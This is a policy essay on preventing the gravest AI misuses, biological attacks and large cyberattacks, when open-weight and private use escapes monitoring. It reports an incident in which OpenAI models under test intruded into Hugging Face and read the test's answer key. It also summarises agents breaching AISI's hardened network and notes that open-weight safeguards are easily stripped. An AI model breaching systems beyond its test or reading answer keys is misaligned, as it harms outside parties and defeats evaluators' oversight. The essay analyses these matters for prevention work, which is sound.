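# Preventing the most dangerous misuses of AI when much of its use cannot be monitored

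## How AI misuse happens and who is placed to stop it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm or commit a serious crime. A company that offers a model through its own online service can watch for misuse, refuse to help and ban the customer. If someone downloads a model and runs it on a private machine, the developer cannot see their requests, ban them or turn the model off. Outsiders also cannot see how AI companies use their own unreleased models or what governments do with AI in classified programmes. This raises the question of whether society can still prevent the worst misuses, above all biological attacks and cyberattacks on essential systems such as hospitals and power grids.

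### Misuse, accidents and disobedient systems

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. They acknowledge that "harmful" is contentious and limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harm. Attacking a hospital's computers or releasing a pathogen would clearly qualify.

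Misuse differs from other AI harms in that a person intends the harm. If an engineer lets a model rewrite a power station's control software and this causes a blackout, that is an accident, however bad the result. An AI system acting against the wishes of the people running it is a third kind of case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control.

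A victim may not be able to tell which of these has happened. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder in its systems. Its investigators could see the attack but not who or what was behind it. "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents," they wrote, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models being tested on their hacking skill. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they had reached the company's production database and read the answer key to the test. This was not misuse, because OpenAI had not intended an attack, but the first days would have looked much the same to Hugging Face's security team if a criminal had been responsible. The difference matters more for prevention than for defence, because the threat of prison can deter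 a criminal but not a model that goes astray in a test.

### Closed models, open-weight models and safeguards

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, a long computation over huge amounts of text and other data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes resources that few organisations have. Inference is cheap by comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how far models get in a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long run costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese.

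Who can stop misuse depends largely on who holds the model file. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the developer keeps the file, and users reach the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. That company can log what users do, restrict them or withdraw access. With an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, anyone can download the file, run it and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

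Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and ban users. Only the trained refusals are part of the model's weights. The other safeguards are part of the service and, as AISI points out, require control over access, so a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up those safeguards. Users who have the weights can often remove the refusals easily.

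Open-weight models still have advantages. An organisation can run one without sending its data to anybody, and no provider can change or retire it. During the July intrusion, Hugging Face's team asked closed models to analyse the attack logs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own hardware.

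### Five steps from a model to its harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. First, someone develops an AI capability. The capability then diffuses, becoming available to various users. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. The use leads to an initial harm, which in misuse means that the first part of the attacker's plan succeeds. That harm then has a wider impact, in lives, money or national security. The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick particular employees into giving access to a company's systems.

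At the development step, a company trains a model that can write persuasive messages. Only the developer, or a government with power over it, can act this early, by leaving a capability out or training the model to refuse. Leaving the capability out is unlikely to work for phishing, because writing a convincing fraudulent email takes the same skill as writing a good business letter. Hacking skill looks easier to leave out, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, has tried. It cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model still had considerable hacking skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June.

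At the diffusion step, the developer decides who gets the model and on what terms. Z.ai first gave its GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The restriction did not last, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* now ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for cyber work. Governments can also restrict distribution. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models after it heard that someone had found a way round the safeguards of one of them, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Diffusion can also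 happen against the developer's will. Meta shared its Llama model with researchers on request, and the weights leaked online within a week.

Then the criminal has the model write the messages, and sends them. If the model is closed, the provider may notice, block the request and close the account. If it runs on the criminal's own computer, the provider can't do any of this, and other people have to make the crime harder or riskier. The target company can make its staff's names and contact details hard to find. Police and courts can make punishment likely enough to deter. Anderljung and Hazell recommend that firms renting out computing power check who their customers are, although this misses anyone who owns a powerful enough computer.

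The initial harm comes when an employee falls for a message and the criminal gets into confidential files. At this stage, preventing harm depends almost entirely on the targeted organisation. Bernardi and colleagues suggest three defences that work without knowing which model wrote the email: training for staff, software that warns of suspect messages, and a rule that only a few people may open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

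In the example's impact stage, the company makes arms and the criminal sells its secrets to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses. More people die as a result. Even at this stage, there are ways to limit the harm. The company could have planted misleading documents among the real ones. Its government can make it less attractive for people with the relevant know-how to work for the buyer, since stolen papers are often of little use without that know-how.

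A real operation has since followed much the same course. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently tied to Russian state espionage, that used Claude to set up and run phishing campaigns against more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or with military drones. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but only after the theft from the drone companies. It says that it shares intelligence from such cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign in detail because the group used Anthropic's own service. If the group had used a downloaded model, investigators would have had to start from what the victims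 found on their own machines.

Acting as early in the chain as possible is not always best, because early measures are blunt. A model without knowledge of viruses is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a medical student. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer later measures where those are good enough. They would restrict the capability itself when the possible harm is very large, when other measures work badly alone, or when the restriction can spare legitimate users. The most dangerous misuses meet the first condition almost by definition. In a biological attack, for example, people would already be infected by the time a response to the initial harm began.

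### Noticing, identifying and responding

Some measures work on everyone alike. A filter that blocks a request need not know who sent it, and a locked laboratory door keeps out strangers of every kind. Enforcement against a particular person asks for more. Somebody must notice the act, somebody must identify the actor, and somebody must be both able and willing to respond in time. The chance of stopping an attempt this way is a product:

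P(stopped) = P(noticed) × P(identified, once noticed) × P(stopped in time, once identified)

Moderate weaknesses in each part compound quickly. If each of the three parts succeeds four times in five, enforcement stops only about half of all attempts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If nobody notices an attempt, even good police can't stop it.

Private machines most directly threaten the ability to notice misuse. Between March and May 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs caught three operators who were using other people's AI servers to power hacking tools. This was possible because the servers were decoys, which the researchers had put on the internet for intruders to find. An operator with a decent computer of his own would have had no reason to use a decoy, so the decoys cannot show how many such operators there are.

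Identification can fail even on a service that its provider watches closely. Anthropic describes a group of extortionists who stole a company's AI access keys, the codes its programs use to log in to a paid AI service. For roughly three weeks they used one of these keys to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Because the key belonged to the company they had stolen it from, even perfect checks of customers' identities would have led the provider to a victim instead of the attackers.

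The third part failed in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits covered in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided not to because the activity did not meet the criteria for an imminent threat, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI banned the account, but the user opened a second one. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police had released her name, the company told the press, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company had noticed the activity and had an account to act on, but its only response,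 the ban, did not keep her off ChatGPT. The police, who could have done more than close an account, did not hear of the matter until after the killings. Nobody can know whether a call to them would have prevented the deaths.

If a model is open-weight, its developer can't respond to misuse, even if it learns exactly who is misusing the model and how. The police can still arrest someone who misuses it on a private computer, but only if something other than the model's records has drawn attention to that person, such as a purchase, an informer or an earlier attack.

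### AI capability in December 2026

The most capable models now work as agents, pursuing a goal through long chains of steps on a computer with little human help. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run. The strongest models are closed, but open-weight models are not far behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general capability in early 2026, and Barry puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

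If that lag holds, a private machine will be able to do before the end of 2027 what only a supervised service can do today, without the provider's filters and bans. Prevention would then depend largely on people who never see what the user asks the model: the sellers of computing power and laboratory supplies, the companies and hospitals under attack, and the police. Its success would depend on whether they can stop enough attempts, and how many is enough depends on how much damage a single successful attempt would do.

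## Uses of AI that outsiders cannot see

Non-public use of AI is use that nobody outside the user's organisation can observe in time to intervene. An outsider can observe a use if the requests and the model's answers pass through its systems in a form it can read. A power company that notices a high electricity bill has not observed the use, and a court that gets the records two years later has observed it too late. If a hosting company could read its customers' requests but never does, their use is still observable, because the company could start reading them at any time. When someone runs a model on their own laptop, no outside company is in a position to read the requests.

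### Unreleased models, confidential accounts and anonymous users

Whether outsiders can see how a model is used does not depend only on whether it has been released. When a company lets an outside laboratory test an unreleased model through a logged service, the company can see every request the laboratory makes. But anyone can download DeepSeek V4-Pro and run it on a private machine, where nobody else can see how they use it.

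An AI provider can see confidential use that the public cannot. A law firm's contract may stop OpenAI from training models on the firm's client documents. But by default, OpenAI still keeps abuse-monitoring logs on API customers for up to 30 days, and these logs may contain prompts and responses.

When AI is used non-publicly, people are less likely to notice an attacker at all, whereas anonymity mainly hides the attacker's identity. The provider of a public chatbot can still see what someone using a false name asks, and can refuse the request or close the account without learning who they are.

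### Five cases

| Use | Who can see it | Who can stop it | How quickly | Non-public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a laptop | The user | The police, once they have a suspect | Days at best, often never | Yes |
| The same model on rented cloud machines | The user; the cloud company sees only the rental | The cloud company | Minutes, once it has a reason | Yes, in practice |
| Business account whose provider keeps no records | The provider's software, one request at a time | The provider | At once for a single request; perhaps never for a plan spread over many | Partly |
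| An AI company's own research agents | The company | The company | Minutes, if it notices | Yes |
| Classified military system | Officials with clearance | Commanders; courts and legislatures later | At once from inside, months or years from outside | Yes |

Someone running a model on a laptop can keep using it after disconnecting from the internet, and the developer cannot recall the model. Some developers supply filters with the weights. Users can trivially switch these off, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, although the filters still help prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated users.

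When someone runs a model on a rented machine, the cloud company can turn the machine off. The company knows who pays and how hard the chips are working, but it does not normally see the prompts, which go to software that the customer controls. It could usually inspect the machine if it had a reason to. Confidential computing largely removes that option by keeping the customer's data encrypted in memory, so the company's staff cannot read it, though they can still cut the customer off. If the customer instead pays a hosting company for answers from the same model, the host runs the software and receives every prompt in readable form.

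Business accounts without records are the hardest case to classify. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises approved customers that the company will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff will not have the content for review. Software still checks each exchange as it passes and can block an openly dangerous one, but it checks each exchange separately. If an attacker divides a plan into fifty innocent-looking questions over a week, nobody at the provider can piece it together afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing that is meant to find such patterns. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, the customer's content would stay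 on the customer's own infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls.

Anthropic requires 30 days of records for its strongest models, unless it expressly authorises an exception. Its *API and data retention* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among these models. Eligible customers can still use earlier models without records. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement for the 5.1 models after business customers complained, but Anthropic's documentation, which also covers the later 5.2 models, still applies it to both 5.1 models. From autumn 2026, Anthropic is phasing in an option for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. Anthropic,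 the customer, Amazon or Google may therefore hold the records of a given model's use.

An AI company's research agents, which write code and run experiments for its staff, can be closely monitored and still count as non-public, because everyone monitoring them works for the company. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes the dangers of such internal models as "invisible to the public, policymakers, and third-party auditors". Internal monitoring can catch an employee who misuses the models, but it doesn't protect outsiders if the company's leaders misuse them. It also doesn't warn outsiders when a test goes wrong, as Hugging Face found in July.

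Whether the use of a classified military system is fully non-public depends partly on what counts as the user's organisation. If it is the whole state, nearly every inspector with a security clearance is an insider. For preventing misuse, it makes more sense to draw the line around the chain of command, because an inspector who does not report to the commander can object to an order that everyone below the commander would obey. If such an inspector can watch the system at work and have it halted, the use is not fully non-public. The use still counts as fully non-public if the inspector can only read a file the following year, though that review may be useful.

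### The growth of open-weight use

The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from customers' programs to many models and hosting companies. It measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. According to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Total weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens over the same period. Open-weight traffic therefore grew more than a hundredfold, from about 1.7 trillion tokens a week to about 195 trillion, while closed-model traffic grew roughly fifteenfold.

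The share is lower elsewhere. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models reached 56% of tokens in August 2026 on Vercel, which runs a similar gateway for software developers. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, put open models at roughly a third of real-world use in July. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2026) found that their share of usage in companies rose from 11% to 19% in a year. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models, but a simpler explanation for its low figure is that large companies are slower to switch models than the price-conscious developers who use OpenRouter and Vercel. All four sources show that open-weight models have a substantial share, and the two that compare dates a year apart both show it growing.

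A model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of users. Agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, up from 19% in December 2025, because an agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person, so a few hundred busy agents can use more tokens than thousands of people. Business Standard (2026) notes that closed models still dominate everyday chatbot use. Dangerous use would barely show up in these totals, since even a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI little more than a dollar.

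More importantly for prevention, outsiders can see all of the traffic on OpenRouter and Vercel. It passes through the marketplace and then through a host, and each company along the way can see the entire prompt and response, as anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains. Much other open-weight use is visible in the same way. Fireworks, a company that hosts such models, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, compared with OpenRouter's daily average of about 36 trillion in late November. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running models themselves, because a host manages the machines for them.

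A company that can see requests may still not supervise how its service is used. The security firm Dragos spent several months sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and fake login keys, so that Dragos could tell if anyone had read the prompt and tried to use its contents. At least three providers showed signs of leaking customers' data, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. Dragos also looked at a marketplace that sends each request to the reseller offering the lowest price. The sellers it traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who could read and keep whatever customers sent. Use through such a seller is not strictly non-public, since the seller can see it, but no one could rely on the seller to report a terrorist.

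Promises not to keep records also proved hard to check. After Dragos's report, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and withdrawn the no-records label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, admitted that its security monitoring had extracted and stored web addresses from customers' requests, including some requests made under a no-records promise. Customers who rely on such a promise may have less privacy than they expect, and outsiders may be wrong to assume that no records exist.

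### How much use is truly hidden

Nobody appears to have measured non-public use of AI directly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, lists locally hosted models, closed internal systems and use by large organisations among the things missing from its data. Such use is hard to measure because counting the requests on a private machine requires being able to observe them.

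Surveys come closest to measuring private use. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Only 51% of those using open models had them in a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. About four in ten of the developers surveyed therefore had an open model in a working product (0.79 × 0.51 = 0.40). Users of open models commonly complained about deployment, maintenance and infrastructure, which suggests that many were running the models themselves. But the figures also include developers who pay a host to run an open model for them, so four in ten is not an estimate of private use.

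Surveys about AI computing on organisations' own premises are more relevant to unseen use. In a Deloitte survey, 64% of respondents had begun at least limited deployments of such facilities. Cisco's *Where should AI live?* reports that 60% of the 1,201 IT leaders surveyed had already moved some AI work back onto their premises. Cisco commissioned that survey and sells equipment for such sites. Both percentages count organisations, not the amount of AI work they do on site, so a bank that runs one small model itself and sends everything else to OpenAI would count the same as a bank that runs all its models itself.

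Use by individuals is harder still to estimate. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp run open-weight models on an ordinary computer, but Ollama also has a cloud mode, so a count of its users would mix private use with use that a company can see. Download counts do not help much, because one person may download a model and never open it, another may copy a single download onto a thousand machines, and automated systems may fetch the same file every night. Small models also run inside other software on phones and laptops, often without the owner choosing them. There seem to be no public figures on how much AI work runs under confidential computing.

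The evidence on governments consists mostly of rules, which show where officials are supposed to do their work but not how much of it they do there. Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, has barred its staff since October 2023 from giving confidential information to generative AI. Depending on how secret the material is, they may use models on the government's own premises once someone has confirmed that the environment is secure. Hong Kong told its departments in July 2026 not to put classified or personal data into public AI platforms. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict the processing of critical workloads abroad. Such rules push sensitive work towards machines that foreign providers cannot see, and sometimes that no provider can see.

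AI companies disclose a little about their own use of AI. According to AI Frontiers, Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI by August 2025, and its engineers had a coding assistant that outsiders could not buy. At that time, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the leading mathematics competition for school students, and it did not plan to release the model for months. These examples show that internal use exists and matters to the companies, but they include only what the companies chose to disclose.

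### Legitimate reasons for private use

Developers in Mozilla's survey named cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing a model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds security, control, and the ability to audit and modify the software.

Dragos's findings strengthen the already strong case for privacy. Doctors have patients' records and lawyers have clients' secrets. A setting that forbids a provider to store this information does not protect it from a thief who is already inside the provider's systems. In Dragos's tests, some of the requests that thieves took from breached providers had that setting turned on. Prompts stay off other people's servers only when the model runs on the user's own machine.

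Cost is a good reason to choose an open-weight model but a weaker reason to run it privately. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter but less than a quarter of the tokens, so the average closed-model token costs roughly ten times as much as an open-weight one. A customer can get most of that saving by using an open-weight model through a hosting company. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for running models at home or in an office costs $6,950, before electricity and the time spent running it, and Dragos considers this worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work. Buying machines makes more financial sense for an organisation that would keep them busy all day.

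Security teams sometimes need a model that no provider can interrupt, as Hugging Face did when closed models' filters blocked its investigation. AI companies also have a security reason to keep some use out of outsiders' view. They need to test a dangerous model before releasing it, and every additional person or connection with access gives thieves another way to steal it. AI Frontiers worries about hidden models but considers this internal testing good. It wants companies to tell the government more about their strongest models and to protect those models better from rivals and spies.

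For governments, national control matters as much as secrecy. A ministry that builds a public service on a foreign company's closed model can lose the service if a foreign government blocks the model, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June. With an open-weight model on its own machines, the ministry can keep the service running whatever the developer or the developer's government decides.

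Only a few people would use a private model for an attack, and far more have these reasons to use one. A rule that forced everyone onto logged services would send hospital records through the kind of companies that Dragos caught leaking, and it would let foreign providers see other countries' government work. It also probably would not stop attackers, who could keep using the copies of models they already have. Any restriction on private use therefore has serious drawbacks, and only some misuses are grave enough to justify one.

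## Which misuses are dangerous enough to require prevention

Societies deal with most crimes after they happen. Police and courts try to find and punish offenders, and the prospect of punishment deters other people. Governments do not open every letter to prevent mail fraud. For a few crimes, they consider the risk too great to wait and control the means in advance, which is why a shop may sell kitchen knives to anyone but not plutonium. The case for restricting private use of AI depends on which of its misuses are too dangerous to deal with only after they happen.

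### When punishment comes too late

The scale of the harm matters most, because it determines how many failures society can tolerate. Police can miss some offenders when each crime does limited harm, but they cannot miss any when one success could kill a million people. It also matters whether the harm can be undone, as when a bank refunds stolen money, and whether it spreads faster than people can contain it. Finally, punishment does not deter someone who plans to die in the attack, expects never to be identified, or lives under a government that protects them.

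Even when the harm is irreversible and the offender can't be deterred, a misuse requires prevention only if it could harm many people. Murder is irreversible and some murderers plan to die, but knives stay on sale because one person with a knife can kill only a few people.

Fraud is among the milder misuses by these criteria, even though its total cost is large. AI lets a gang run the same scam on thousands of people, but the losses are spread across many separate victims. Banks can freeze or refund some of the money, and each victim's report gives the police more evidence. Gangs abroad may not fear arrest, but a measure that stops half of all fraud is still worth having.

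Sexual deepfakes, fake sexual images of real people, are worse in one way, because nobody can delete every copy once an image spreads. But they harm one person at a time, and an offender who knows the victim from school or work is easier to find and has a lot to lose. Strong laws and quick removal can therefore prevent or limit much of the harm.

Ransomware is harder to classify. Criminals, often operating from countries that will not extradite them, lock an organisation's files and demand payment. A company with good backups recovers, but patients may die if a hospital has to turn them away. A single attack does roughly as much damage as a large fraud, but attacks on a hundred hospitals in the same week would be a national emergency, and AI agents make it easier for one gang to run many attacks at once.

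An attack on a power grid can be recoverable or catastrophic. When hackers cut the power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours. If attackers destroyed large transformers, replacing them could take a year or more, and people who depend on heating, clean water or medical equipment would start dying long before that. States are the most capable of such an attack, and the threat of retaliation can deter them, but only if the victim can work out who did it.

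An engineered epidemic meets every criterion. The virus spreads before doctors recognise it, nobody can undo its release, and the attacker may not care about surviving. Righetti (2025) estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

The misuses that require prevention are biological attacks and the largest cyberattacks, which are also the rarest. Fraud and deepfakes hurt people every day, while nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with an engineered virus. The case for prevention therefore depends on evidence about how much more likely AI makes these attacks.

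### Uplift in the laboratory

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available, such as a search engine. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the book, even if its contents are dangerous. To measure uplift, researchers therefore need a comparison group that does the same work without the model.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous content. The other 76 had the internet with AI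 blocked. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day, on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The participants received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use a language model. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

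Success meant completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

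Sceptics have long argued that a lack of practical skill, not of information, holds novices back. Active Site's trial, in which language models made little difference at the laboratory bench, gives them some support, especially when compared with a study done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

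But some details do not fit the sceptics' account. The researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on practical skill, yet novices did much better at it than expected, even without AI. They did far worse at assembling DNA, where the models frequently made mistakes in the analysis. That analysis does not depend on manual skill, and better models may make fewer mistakes in it. The participants were also inexperienced with AI, and 40% of those who had access to it never showed a model a photograph of their work.

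The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper end of the statistical range around the main result is 2.62 times the comparison group's success rate. That would mean a success rate of about 17%, a gain of about ten percentage points. The work was also easier than a real attempt would be, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

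Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions for the three core tasks:

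| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the predictions that were furthest from the results. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 (including one caused by a laboratory accident) from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would have raised it to 0.7% if AI had made novices five times as successful.

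The models in the trial are now more than a year old. The forecasters expected that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had overestimated AI in the laboratory, but as Parry and colleagues point out, AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so they could underestimate AI next time.

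### From laboratory skill to epidemic risk

A government deciding on safeguards needs to know the risk, but a trial measures skill. To connect the two, Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, built a model for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. The model covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It excludes states, and attacks with agents such as anthrax.

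The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × (1 − O) × R × E × D

The calculation runs separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else it covers, then adds up the results. The table gives the central estimates and, where they differ between groups, lists them in that order. "AI coaching" means that AI both teaches laboratory skills and helps plan an attack.

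| Quantity | Baseline | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| A: people in the group | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same |
| L: share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| O: share whom others would still catch or stop | One to two thirds | Same |
| R: people per million who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| E: chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same |
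| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same |

A, L and O together give the number of people who could carry out such an attack. Multiplying that number by R gives the number of attempts, multiplying again by E gives the number of epidemics, and multiplying by D gives the number of deaths. The published totals come from simulations over wide ranges, so multiplying the central figures does not reproduce them exactly.

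With AI coaching, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises less, from 0.15% a year to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people come from groups whose members are much less likely to try. Over ten years, the chance would rise from 1.5% to nearly 10%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. This is an average over many possible futures, including a few in which millions die, though no attack succeeds in most of them. Righetti values the increase at roughly $100 billion a year, the level OpenAI's safety framework defines as severe harm.

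L contributes most to the increase, and a laboratory trial can help estimate it. R is much harder to estimate because there have been so few cases of bioterrorism. AI does not change E or D in this scenario, but it could if it also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses. Righetti estimates 50,000 expected deaths a year in that case.

The yearly chance of an epidemic with AI coaching is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower central estimates, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement suggests that the estimate is not just one person's opinion, but they were judging the same thin evidence.

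The forecast also depends on AI enabling an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Active Site's 2025 trial tested easier tasks and did not find an effect that large, though it was too small to rule one out. The forecast therefore estimates what would happen if AI became that capable and nobody added safeguards, not the risk from 2025's AI models.

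### Cyberattacks without a skilled attacker

A model working as an agent can do all the work of a cyberattack, whereas a person still has to do the work in a laboratory. Someone with no skill could therefore carry out nearly any cyberattack the model is capable of.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and published the results on 1 December 2026. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for the model to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that nobody deliberately planted one in Zero Energy. The models started with a connection to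 the network but no password. Their only instruction was to take control of the computers in the research division.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's much easier simulated company attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

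Several of the test conditions favoured the attacker:

- OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.
- Protective software ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice the intruder and respond.
- One important Windows protection did not work well in the simulation, so AISI turned it off, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.
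- A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in through the company's outward-facing machines.

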